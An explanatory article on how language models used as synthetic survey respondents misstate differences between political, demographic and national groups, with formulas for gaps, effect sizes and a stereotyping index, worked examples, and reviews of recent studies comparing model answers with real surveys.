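# How language models trained on web text distort differences between political and social groups

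## What counts as a distorted group difference?

Social scientists and market-research firms now ask large language models to answer survey questions as a Republican, a Catholic or a person over 65 would, or to estimate what these groups think on average. The answers often misstate how the groups differ. Two groups may appear further apart than they really are, closer together, or in the wrong order. To tell these errors apart, researchers need answers from real people and statistics that measure differences between groups separately from variation within each group.

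### How a model learns about groups

Training starts with a very large body of human writing, much of it from the web. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the token the human author actually wrote more probable. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the author's token. A model that has had only this training is called a base model.

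A base model learns about a group from what members write, what others write about them, and how often each happens. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2025) illustrates the consequence with the word "nurse". Working in healthcare is part of the word's meaning, while its frequent appearance with "she" reflects present-day society. Both leave the same kind of trace in text, and next-word prediction gives the model no basis for treating them differently. The position paper goes on to argue that harmful bias is inevitable in models of the current design. The narrower point relevant here is that how often writers attribute an opinion to conservatives need not match the share of conservatives who hold it.

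A base model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower goal. They show the model instructions with good responses, then have people compare pairs of responses and train the model towards the kind people prefer. Some researchers fine-tune on survey data instead, to make the output match real answers. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief, reported that models trained with human feedback represented general public opinion less well than models trained without it.

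### How researchers obtain group answers

Researchers usually use a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a person with stated traits. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, listed a person's age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party, told the model to predict how "this specific person" would answer, and accepted only a single letter in reply. A model answering as a person is called a synthetic respondent. A set of synthetic respondents is called a silicon sample, a term Argyle and colleagues introduced in 2023. If the prompt also contains a real person's earlier answers, the result is called a digital twin.

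A researcher can also ask the model about the group directly instead of simulating respondents. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026) used both methods in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*. In one condition, the model answered three loneliness questions as, say, a French person over 65. In the other, it stated what percentage of such people would get each possible total score. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) describes two ways to obtain a distribution of answers from a model, either from the probabilities it assigns internally to the answer options or from the percentages it writes out.

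Researchers also use language models to label text. They give the model speeches or posts, ask it to label each one (by how conservative it is, for example), and compare the average labels of two parties' texts. In this case, the benchmark is the judgement of human coders or a known fact about the authors.

These methods do not all yield the same statistics. A stated average includes no measure of spread. Asking one persona the same question a hundred times produces variation, but this variation comes from randomness in the model's choice of words and need not resemble the variation among a hundred people.

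### Five errors

Suppose two groups answer the same question on a numbered scale. The group gap is the difference between their average answers. The within-group spread is the standard deviation of answers within a group, roughly the typical distance between a member's answer and the group's average.

A model can get two groups' averages wrong and still get the gap between them right. Li and colleagues measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 9. In their French probability sample, adults aged 18 to 34 averaged 5.05 and those over 65 averaged 4.06. With persona prompts, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash gave 4.34 and 3.40. Both figures are about 0.7 too low, but the model put older adults 0.93 below younger ones, close to the true gap of 1.00. Under one wording of the prompt, six to nine of every 50 older-adult answers were unusable, so the match may be partly luck. The error in a gap equals the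 error in one average minus the error in the other, so the gap is distorted only when the two errors differ. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found that digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults, and uneven errors like these can distort the gaps between groups.

Exaggeration means that the gap between groups is larger in the model's answers than among people. The gap is still based on a real difference, as in the "kernel of truth" account of human stereotypes. Compression means that the gap is smaller in the model's answers. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as reading a newspaper in a given setting. The differences they estimated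 between societies were 43% to 49% as large as those measured in a survey.

Studies differ on whether models exaggerate or shrink group differences. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reported for the Pew Research Center that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, used an older Pew survey and mostly smaller, freely downloadable models, and found that the typical gap between groups was about a fifth as large as among human respondents.

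Flattening means that answers within a group vary less in the model's output than among people. It can occur even when the gaps between groups are nearly right. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six models the profiles of 93,901 respondents to the World Values Survey and asked for each one's life satisfaction. Satisfaction rose by 0.22 points per step of income among people and by 0.24 to 0.28 in the models, but the average spread within an income group was 2.17 among people and between 0.86 and 1.64 in the models. Part of this loss comes from the study's design. The best guess based on a person's income, age and country, without knowing how their past year went, is near the average for such people, so even ideal guesses vary less than people's actual answers.

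Researchers have not settled on terms for these errors. Wang and colleagues call a shrunken gap "flattening", and Powdthavee calls a shrunken spread "compression", so readers have to check which quantity each study measured before comparing results.

The remaining error is ranking groups in the wrong order. With two groups, this means the estimated gap has the wrong sign. Mistral Small 4 estimated that older French adults were 0.93 points lonelier than younger ones, but in the survey they were a full point less lonely. With many groups, the correlation between estimated and surveyed differences measures how well the estimates preserve the order. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, this correlation averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, so the models often attributed differences to the wrong societies, in addition to understating them.

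These distortions may not show in the overall result. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk et al., 2026) describes three imaginary models that all reproduce a population's pooled answers exactly. One gives every group the same distribution, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and the third has the right amount of difference but assigns it to the wrong groups. Real models came closest to the third. Across 164 combinations of model, question and answer method, the median score for group-level accuracy was 0.83 out of 1, while the median score for capturing which groups resemble each other was 0.06.

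### Formulas and a worked example

Write m₁ and m₂ for the two group averages and s for the within-group spread, and assume for simplicity that s is the same in both groups. The gap is

G = m₂ − m₁

Cohen's d, a common measure of effect size, expresses the gap in units of the spread:

d = G / s

The share of variance explained, η² (eta-squared), is the part of all variation in answers that lies between the groups. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and

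η² = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

It runs from 0, where group membership carries no information about the answer, to 1, where it fixes the answer completely. When the two groups are equally large, each average lies G/2 away from the overall average. The between-group variance is then G²/4, which gives

η² = (G²/4) / (G²/4 + s²) = d² / (d² + 4)

Chen and colleagues compute η² for a model and for people in the same way and subtract. The result is their stereotyping index:

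stereotyping index = η² (model) − η² (people)

Suppose two equally large groups answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7. One group averages 3.2 and the other 4.8, with a spread of 1.7 in each. The gap is 1.6, so d is 1.6/1.7, or 0.94. The between-group variance is 0.8² = 0.64 and the within-group variance is 1.7² = 2.89, so η² is 0.64/3.53, or 0.18. The other rows of the table show what happens when a model changes the gap, the spread or both.

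| Answers | Averages | Gap | Spread | d | η² | Stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 and 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.94 | 0.18 | |
| Model: spread falls | 3.2 and 4.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.67 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Model: gap doubles | 2.4 and 5.6 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.88 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Model: gap doubles, spread falls | 2.4 and 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 5.33 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Model: gap halves, spread falls | 3.6 and 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

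Flattening alone raises η² from 0.18 to 0.64, a larger increase than doubling the gap produces. In the last row, the model halves the real gap between the groups, yet the stereotyping index is still positive. A high η² or d therefore does not show that a model exaggerated the gap. A study has to report both the gap in scale points and the spread within each group.

Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. In their main prompt, they asked for one answer per person. A model that had learned every group's distribution perfectly could still give each member the group's most common answer. The share of variation explained (η²) would then approach 1 wherever those answers differed. The single-answer format probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the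 index stayed positive when the researchers asked for a probability for each option. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, the median index was 0.08 with single answers and 0.10 with probabilities.

Chen and colleagues also measured gaps directly, as the difference between the highest and lowest group in the share of members who choose the upper end of the scale. By that measure the median gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers was 2.3 times the human one on the same survey. But shares react to flattening too. Assume bell-shaped answers in the worked example. Among people, 32% of one group and 68% of the other then lie above the midpoint of 4, a difference of 36 percentage points. If the spread falls to 0.6 and the averages stay where they are, the shares become 9% and 91%, and the difference is 82 points. On a scale with several steps, the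 averages are the safer evidence of exaggeration. (With a yes-or-no question the problem disappears, since the share is the average.)

η² treats answer codes as numbers, so it makes no sense for answers without a natural order. For those, Chen and colleagues use Cramér's V, which measures the association between two sets of categories and also runs from 0 to 1. Like η², it rises when the members of each group become more alike.

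### The human benchmark and its errors

All five errors are departures from what people answer, so the quality of the human data limits what anyone can conclude about a model. The preferred source is a probability survey, which selects people at random, each with a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) reports a typical case, in which 3,488 of 4,069 sampled panel members responded in June 2026, for a margin of sampling error of 1.8 percentage points. The response rate falls to 3% after counting people who refused to join the panel or later dropped out. Weighting can correct for known imbalances of age or education, but it cannot fully correct for unknown differences between people who take part and people who do not. If those differences are larger in one party than in the other, the survey's measured gap between the parties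 will be wrong.

A gap is also less certain than either average, because it includes the error in both. With 200 people per group in the worked example, the 95% margin of error is about 0.24 for each average and 0.33 for the gap, so a model with a gap of 1.9 instead of 1.6 might not be exaggerating.

Opt-in surveys, which people join themselves for small payments, are also vulnerable to bogus respondents. The Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five AI bot accounts could earn $30,000 a month from such surveys, compared with about $22 from its own panel. Atske (2026) reported in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method reliably solves the problem. The choice of human sample can also change how accurate a model appears. In Li and colleagues' data for France, the loneliness gap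 was −1.00 in the probability sample (95% interval −1.36 to −0.62) and −0.52 in the opt-in sample (−0.92 to −0.12). GPT-5.6 Terra, with persona prompts, produced a gap of −0.23, which differed from the probability sample by 0.76 points and from the opt-in sample by only 0.29.

People also answer survey questions inconsistently. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, cites a figure of 79.5% for how often people's answers match when they are asked General Social Survey questions twice. This noise widens the spread of human answers and lowers the human η², so even a model that captured everyone's settled opinion would tend to score slightly above zero on the stereotyping index.

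### The model's own lean

A chatbot without a persona will usually still answer a survey question, and its answers may be closer to one party's than another's. This is the model's own political lean. The research paper behind the Stanford brief, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured this lean by comparing models' answers to Pew survey questions with the answers of different demographic groups.

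A lean and a distorted group difference can each occur without the other. If a left-leaning model lowers both averages in the worked example by 0.5, to 2.7 and 4.3, both are wrong but the gap is still 1.6. If it lowers only the 4.8 average by the same amount, the gap shrinks to 1.1, which is compression. The second case is an example of group-dependent error, which is measurement error whose average differs between the groups being compared.

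*The Hidden Bias* (2025) has a model respond to a set of political propositions first as itself, then as "a man" or "a person from Canada". Subtracting the first result from the second removes the model's own lean and leaves the effect of the persona, which the paper uses as its measure of stereotyping. The measure includes no human answers, so it cannot show whether men or Canadians really differ by that much.

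Eriksson and colleagues also asked their four models to rate the same scenarios without naming a society. For three models, these default ratings were closest to the ones the model gave for the United States. For the fourth, the United States was second closest. The default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own ratings. Among the 90 surveyed societies, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th in closeness to the default, depending on the model.

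## How far do models exaggerate political differences?

Three American teams compared synthetic respondents' answers with real survey answers in 2026, and all three found that the models' answers depend too much on group membership. The size of the error varies enormously between questions. Part of the error comes from flattening, and part may come from how the researchers measured it.

### How much politics explains

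Chen and colleagues took ten questions from the General Social Survey of 2016 to 2024, on subjects including abortion, gun permits and trust in other people, and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. For each question, they picked about 100 real respondents and gave their profiles to four models. These were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Meta's freely downloadable model, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. The human figures came from the full surveys, which had 14,704 usable American respondents and 91,774 worldwide.

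One of the American questions is whether everyone is better off if the man works outside the home and the woman looks after the family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. The exaggeration is greater for confidence in banks, where the figures are 1.5% and up to 67%. Liberals and conservatives hardly disagree about banks. The share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13% to 24% across the survey's seven political categories.

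Most of the results are much milder. Chen and colleagues computed the stereotyping index for each combination of a question and a grouping, such as education or political views, and took the median for each model and prompt. The medians range from 0.03 to 0.10 on the General Social Survey and from 0.03 to 0.14 on the World Values Survey. These ranges exclude one condition in which the smaller Llama gave invalid answers 85% of the time. Group membership therefore typically explains 3 to 14 percentage points more of the variation in a model's answers than in people's, compared with about 65 points more for confidence in banks.

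The evidence on politics is also narrower than the size of the study suggests. The index needs answers with a natural order, and Chen and colleagues treat only three of the ten American questions that way: happiness, gender roles and confidence in banks. Their World Values Survey analysis groups people by country, education, age and sex, but never by politics. Abortion and gun permits, on which American parties are far apart, are measured only with Cramér's V, the measure for unordered answers. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median V was 0.15 higher than among people, and the difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in 22 of 40 combinations of question and grouping. Chen and colleagues report no separate result for abortion or gun permits.

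Sample size creates a further difficulty. The human η² rests on thousands of respondents and the model's on about 100 profiles per question. In small samples η² comes out too high, because group averages differ by chance even when the groups are alike. With k groups and n respondents, answers that have nothing to do with group membership still give, on average,

η² = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

For seven political categories and 100 respondents, this is 6/99, or 0.06, which is about as large as the typical index on the American survey. For sex, with two categories, it is only 0.01. Chen and colleagues could have removed the problem by computing the human figure from samples of 100 real people, but they report no such comparison. Chance cannot produce an index near 0.67, so the extreme results hold, but the medians are less reliable.

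### A wider gap or more uniform groups?

Chen and colleagues do not report how much of the rise in η² comes from wider gaps and how much from flattening, but their figures allow a rough test. The ratio of between-group to within-group variance equals η² / (1 − η²). Suppose the model reproduced the gaps between groups exactly, so that flattening produced the whole rise in η². The model's within-group spread, as a fraction of the human one, would then have to be

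r = √[ η²(people) / (1 − η²(people)) × (1 − η²(model)) / η²(model) ]

The table applies this to the two political examples and to an invented case with an index of 0.08, near the middle of the published medians.

| Case | η², people | η², model | Spread needed if gaps are unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in banks | 0.015 | 0.67 | 9% of the human spread |
| Gender roles | 0.10 | 0.60 to 0.69 | 22% to 27% |
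| Invented typical case | 0.02 | 0.10 | 43% |

The six models in Powdthavee's study of life satisfaction kept between 40% and 76% of the human spread within income groups. That much flattening would be enough to produce the typical case without any exaggeration. The result for gender roles would take more flattening than any of those six models showed, but a prompt that allows only one answer per person, from four options, could well cause that much.

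Flattening alone cannot explain the banks result. If the model's answers have only 9% of the human spread, nearly all the answers within a political category must be the same one of the three options. The averages of any two categories would then be almost identical or at least a full step apart, whereas among people they differ by a small fraction of a step. The gap between the averages must also have grown, but the published figures don't give the increase in scale points.

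On yes-or-no questions, which are common in policy surveys, a wider gap between groups and greater uniformity within them are mostly the same error, because the share of a group that says yes determines the spread within it. If that share is p, the spread is √(p(1 − p)). If 40% of one group and 60% of an equally large group say yes, each group has a spread of 0.49, and η² is 0.04. If a model moves the shares to 10% and 90%, the spread falls to 0.30 and η² rises to 0.64. A researcher can therefore just report the gap in percentage points.

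### A lookup table does as well

Chen and colleagues built a lookup table from half of the survey respondents as a simpler alternative to a language model. To predict what a conservative woman with a degree thinks about gun permits, for example, the table for the American survey returns the most common answer among people with the same education, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people match, it uses a broader group. Chen and colleagues then compared how often the table and the models predicted the exact answers of people from the other half.

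| Predictor, one answer per person | Correct, General Social Survey | Median stereotyping index | Correct, World Values Survey | Median stereotyping index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6% | 0.03 | 17.9% | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.9% | 0.05 | 24.9% | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 0.05 | 17.0% | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 0.08 | 23.6% | 0.11 |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | not reported | 38.8% | not reported |

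When asked for probabilities instead of a single answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was as accurate as the table on the American survey. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, used the same traits and did better than both, with 62.2% correct. On the World Values Survey, no model came close to matching the table. Exact matches are hard to get there because many questions have ten-point scales, but the models also did worse than the table when Chen and colleagues measured how many points each prediction was off.

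The comparison favours the table in one respect, because the table contains real answers to the test questions and the models received only a profile. It shows that a researcher who already has such answers gains nothing by asking one of these models to predict individuals. It is weaker evidence about new questions, for which no table exists.

Chen and colleagues did not publish the table's index, which might also have helped to explain the stereotyping. The table gives everyone with the same profile the same answer, so its index is probably well above zero even though its data are accurate. Subtracting that index from a model's would show how much of the model's distortion comes from false information about groups and how much from always choosing the most likely answer.

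More capable models did not stereotype less. In both families and on both surveys, the stronger model had the higher median index wherever the answers were usable. With probability answers on the American survey, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.10 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.06. Llama also became more accurate with size, which may be connected to its higher index. A small model that answers erratically adds random variation within every group, which lowers η², so its low index is weak evidence that it represents the groups well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest model in the study, so the trend may not extend to the stronger models released since.

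### Choosing a group to target

Companies and campaigns often use surveys to find the group most favourable to something. Chen and colleagues based a test on this, finding which group gave the largest share of answers at the high end of the scale, and how much larger that share was than the lowest group's, both for people and for the models.

The models usually made the gaps between groups two to four times as large as they were in the surveys. Depending on the model, the median ratio of the model's gap to the survey's ran from 1.3 to 4.1 on the American survey and from 2.0 to 4.7 on the World Values Survey. With single answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed to the wrong group in 50% of American cases and 72% of World Values Survey cases.

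Some of the differences were almost entirely invented. One question asks whether the government or individuals should be responsible for making sure that everyone is provided for. Among people, the share answering at the high end of the scale differs by less than 5 percentage points between education levels. In the model's answers, it differs by 74 points (95% interval 60 to 86). Chen and colleagues count a difference as spurious if it is at most 10 points among people and at least 25 in the model's answers. On the World Values Survey, this happened in 28% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in up to 41% for other models.

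These rates have the same weakness as the medians, because the test compares about 100 synthetic respondents per question with the full human survey. If a survey sampled 20 real people from each of five groups, and 30% of every group would choose a given answer, chance alone would put the highest and lowest groups about 24 points apart on average, close to the threshold for a spurious split. Chance would also decide which group came first. The gap could be smaller for a model if its answers vary less than people's. The 74-point difference is far larger than these chance gaps, but the rates of 50% and 72% are harder to interpret without knowing how often 100 real respondents would have pointed to the wrong group.

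A wrong choice matters little when the two leading groups are close, for example one point apart. Chen and colleagues define a measure of the real support that a team gives up by choosing the model's group, but they report no results for it in the paper.

### Relying on party

Chen and colleagues put both party and political views in every American profile, so the models received two strongly related political cues. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) examined which parts of a profile models use. They tested 18 models, from commercial cloud services to "micro" models, on a broad set of policy issues from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American political survey. They compared the models' predictions with real people's answers, both person by person and in aggregate.

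On every issue, the models relied heavily on the respondent's stated party. Shor and colleagues found much less evidence that the models used other characteristics accurately. The models still beat random guessing, and the larger cloud models generally did best, but the researchers judged the error rates too high for marketers or public officials. Newer models improved too little on older ones for the researchers to expect the problem to go away by itself.

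A model can rely heavily on party without exaggerating the gap between parties. Suppose 25% of white Republicans and 55% of Black Republicans support some policy, and Black Republicans make up 3% of the two groups combined. Overall support is then 26%. A model that uses party alone estimates 26% for both groups. Its Republican average is right, and so is the gap with Democrats if their average is also right, but its estimate for Black Republicans is 29 points too low.

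Shor and colleagues found that the real models performed substantially worse on less common combinations of traits, such as Black Republicans. This undercuts one of the main arguments for synthetic respondents, that they could stand in for groups too small or too hard to reach for an ordinary survey. The models are also difficult to check on such groups because there is little human data to compare them with. With 50 respondents, the 95% margin of error for a percentage near 50 is about 14 points, so a model could look badly wrong or quite accurate by chance.

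The predictions also depended on the order in which the models received information, though order should not matter. When Shor and colleagues reordered the same information without changing its wording, estimates of overall opinion sometimes moved by ten percentage points or more. If reordering shifts the estimates for one party more than the other, it can create or remove a predicted difference between them.

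Chen and colleagues found a similar instability in individual answers. Reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the two Claude models' predictions on the American survey, compared with 1% to 3% when they ran the same prompt twice. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, also got significantly different results from the same prompt over a three-month period. An estimate of how much a model exaggerates therefore applies to a particular prompt and date.

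### Digital twins and real polls

The profiles in these studies contain only a few traits. A digital twin is given a real person's earlier answers, which should leave less room for stereotypes. If a Republican supports gun control, for example, the twin's profile can include that. The Pew Research Center tested whether surveys of digital twins could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Smith reported in September 2026 that the twin surveys did this poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

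Smith found that even with the extra information, twins tended to overstate differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal. If 95% of all twins give the same answer, two equally large groups can differ by at most 10 points, with 100% in one and 90% in the other. So unless one group is much smaller than the other, the inflated differences and the near-unanimous answers must come mostly from different questions. Averaging over a whole questionnaire would then partly hide both errors, because the model overstates disagreement between groups on some subjects and removes almost all disagreement on others.

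Poll reports usually compare groups by the percentage that chose an answer, and flattening alone can widen the differences between these percentages. Pew's finding is therefore good evidence that a pollster who used digital twins would publish exaggerated differences, but weaker evidence that the twins' average positions are too far apart. The finding also concerns demographic subgroups in general, so it does not establish how much the twins exaggerate the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

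### Are the errors the same for both parties?

Larger errors for Republicans might seem to follow from the left-leaning answers that many chatbots give by default. The arithmetic points the other way if the model also exaggerates. Put answers on a scale where higher numbers are more conservative. Let x be the distance by which a model pushes each party away from the centre, and y the distance by which it shifts everyone to the left. Then

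Democrats' error = −x − y

Republicans' error = x − y

Error in the gap = 2x

If a model pushes each party 8 points outward (x = 8) and shifts both 4 points left (y = 4), it places Democrats 12 points too far left and Republicans only 4 points too far right. The leftward shift adds to the error for Democrats and offsets part of it for Republicans. A uniform lean to the left therefore cannot explain larger errors for Republicans in a model that exaggerates both parties equally. To produce those errors, the model must either push Republicans further outward than Democrats or compress the gap between the parties. For example, if it pulls each party 8 points inward (x = −8) and shifts both 4 points left, Republicans end up 12 points too far left and Democrats 4 points too far right. Pew's results pool many questions and may contain both patterns.

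A study has to report the direction as well as the size of a model's error for each party before anyone can tell whether the model exaggerates the gap between the parties. If the model is off by 12 points for each party, the gap may be 24 points too large, 24 points too small or exactly right, depending on the directions of the two errors.

Even a carefully built synthetic poll may capture party differences on only a few questions. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes an attempt to build the strongest possible synthetic poll, after three earlier studies by the company had largely discouraging results. The synthetic samples recovered the broad pattern of partisan opinion on a narrow set of prominent political questions, but they still failed systematically on almost everything else and in breakdowns by subgroup. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so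 it has an interest in the result.

The first of those studies, *Your Polls on ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), compared synthetic answers with a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and congressional vote by party. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the models missed the overall percentages by 4 to 23 points, and even the best one overstated disapproval of Trump. The average error for core demographic subgroups was about 8 points, and the error on Trump disapproval among Black respondents reached 15 points. These figures support Pew's concern about Black adults, but they are absolute errors, so they do not show whether the models made Black and white Americans too different or too similar.

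Whether a model exaggerates or compresses a gap may depend on the question. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) covered seven topics, including politics, and found that models exaggerate group differences on some topics and compress them on others. A model could produce this pattern by applying much the same partisan gap, say 40 points, to every political question. It would then greatly exaggerate a real gap of 5 points, as on confidence in banks, and halve one of 80 points, as might occur on approval of a president. None of these studies tested this explanation. A test would require plotting the model's gap against the human one for a set of questions with known party gaps from very small to very large.

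## Do models exaggerate or erase differences of race, gender, class and nation?

Outside party politics, studies disagree about whether models exaggerate or shrink the differences between groups. Smith reported that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups, while Wang and colleagues found gaps about a fifth of their real size. Da Silva and colleagues tested 52 combinations of released model, question and answer method. In 43 of them, demographic groups differed less in the model's answers than in the World Values Survey, and in the other nine they differed more. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers and found that only 29% reached positive conclusions about how well models represent demographic groups. It also found that researchers came to opposing conclusions even when they studied the same populations with similar methods.

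### Gaps in points and gaps in units of spread

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. In Powdthavee's study of life satisfaction, GPT-5.6 Luna exaggerated the rise in satisfaction with income by only 18%, but its answers varied just 40% as much as people's within income groups. Cohen's d divides the difference between groups by the spread within them, so one step on the ten-step income scale has a d of 0.10 among people and 0.30 in the model. Researchers would therefore find the model's income gap nearly right if they compared averages, but three times too large if they compared effect sizes.

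Models could also exaggerate the differences between nations relative to the variation within them. Eriksson and colleagues found that models shrink the differences between societies to less than half their real size. But if the spread within each country fell to 30% of its real size, gaps at 46% of their real size would be about 50% larger relative to that spread than they are among people.

Models can also understate both the differences between groups and the overall spread of answers. In *AI as Respondent*, a 2026 conference abstract, models answered as personas built from real people's profiles and rated descriptions of families. Their ratings had a variance of 1.1 to 2.1, compared with 2.4 to 2.6 among people, and differed less between subgroups.

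Findings on the size of the gaps between groups still conflict. Wang and colleagues measured gaps in percentage points, which are hard to confuse with effect sizes, and still found that models greatly shrank them in two surveys. Ratto covered many more subjects and found that models shrank some gaps and exaggerated others.

### Ten surveys and seven topics

In a December 2026 study, Ratto used persona prompts to obtain answers from three leading models for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. Ratto compared these answers with ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models' answers were less accurate than simply giving every group the survey's overall average.

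This is a harder test than it may seem. Suppose 50% of all respondents support a policy, with 44% in one group and 56% in another. The average is then wrong by only 6 points for each group. A model has to come closer than that, and it can fail by getting the overall level wrong, by making the differences too large or by assigning them to the wrong groups. A short formula shows how these errors combine. Let D be the typical distance of the groups from the survey average, b the model's error in the overall level, k the size of the model's group differences relative to the real ones, and r the correlation between the model's differences and the real ones. Then

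mean squared error = b² + D²(1 + k² − 2kr)

For the survey average, b and k are both 0, so the error is D². The table shows the square root of the mean squared error if D is 6 points and the model gets the overall level exactly right.

| Size of the model's group differences | Typical error if r = 0.3 | Typical error if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (survey average) | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.3 times the real size | 5.7 points | 4.4 points |
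| The real size | 7.1 points | 2.7 points |
| Twice the real size | 11.7 points | 7.1 points |

If a model's estimates only weakly track which groups differ, they will be more accurate when they show the groups as nearly alike than when they show the right amount of difference. Even that small advantage could easily be lost, since an error of 4 points in the overall level would raise the total error from 5.7 to 7.0 points. Ratto found that the models rarely reproduced which groups differ most, so a low correlation between estimated and actual differences is probably a large part of the problem.

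The survey average is available only for questions that people have already answered, and it can't be used to compare groups because it always gives a gap of zero. Still, these models' group answers were less accurate than the average, so someone who already knows the overall result would usually do better to ignore the models' answers.

da Silva and colleagues ran a similar comparison on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and social trust. The average matched or beat the model in 157 of 164 combinations. (Ratto is an author of both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

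Some models estimate group opinion much more accurately than others. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses the accuracy of an estimate as the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. On 36 opinion questions from the General Social Survey, covering 20 groups, the models' estimates were overall as accurate as 36 interviews. Estimates from OLMo-3-7B, a small model, were as accurate as 6 interviews, while those from GPT and Claude models were as accurate as 21 to 169. The surveys date from 2016 to 2022, before any of the models, so the models may have memorised some of the results.

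Ratto also found larger errors for disadvantaged groups, meaning people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and racial and ethnic minorities. This agrees with Smith's finding on Black adults. Part of the difference could come from the surveys, because their estimates for smaller groups are noisier, which makes a model look less accurate than it is.

The pattern also does not hold on every question. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted people's views on whether vaccines are safe. Errors were larger for people with less education, although the least educated group had only 21 people. With other traits held constant, errors did not differ reliably by income, sex or religion in any of the models. Party was the only trait associated with larger errors in all three.

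The models in Ratto's study also sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model may make another worse.

### Lost differences in lived experience

Ratto found that the models erased differences between groups in access to services and other aspects of lived experience on some questions, but exaggerated differences by education, sex, and race or ethnicity on others.

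The most likely explanation is that a model tends to give each persona the most common answer in its group. Suppose 8% of high-income people and 20% of low-income people have gone without medical care they needed. Most people in both groups would answer "no", so a model that always gives the most common answer reports 0% for both and erases a 12-point gap. Now suppose 45% of one group and 55% of another favour a policy. The same model reports 0% and 100%, turning a 10-point gap into a 100-point one. Differences therefore disappear when both groups are on the same side of 50% and are exaggerated when they are on opposite sides. Differences in access to services would often disappear, because lacking access is the exception even in most disadvantaged groups. This explanation is an inference, but it would also explain why Pew's digital twins exaggerated some differences and made other answers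 look nearly universal.

A persona also contains little information about such experiences. Whether someone waited months to see a specialist depends on where they live, what insurance they have and whether they fell ill. Age, sex and education are weak evidence about any of these, so they give the model little basis for changing its answer from one persona to the next.

Wang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, with models missing most group differences in attitudes. They gave models the profiles of 1,000 Pew panel members, together with eight of each person's earlier answers, and counted a group difference as reproduced if it was statistically clear, at least 5 percentage points and in the right direction. The typical model reproduced 76% of 474 differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of 807 differences in attitudes. A conventional statistical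 model fitted to other people's answers reproduced 92% and 77% respectively, so it could recover most of the missing differences in attitudes from the same information.

The two results fit together if "circumstances" covers two kinds of question. Some circumstances, such as owning stocks, can be guessed from a trait in the profile, such as income. Others, such as whether someone could get a doctor's appointment, are much harder to guess that way. People with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. To see where the models got such differences from, Wang and colleagues combined one person's earlier answers with another person's profile. The typical model's answers then differed by 51 points between the two income labels in the prompts, but by only 2 points between the actual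 income brackets of the people who gave the earlier answers.

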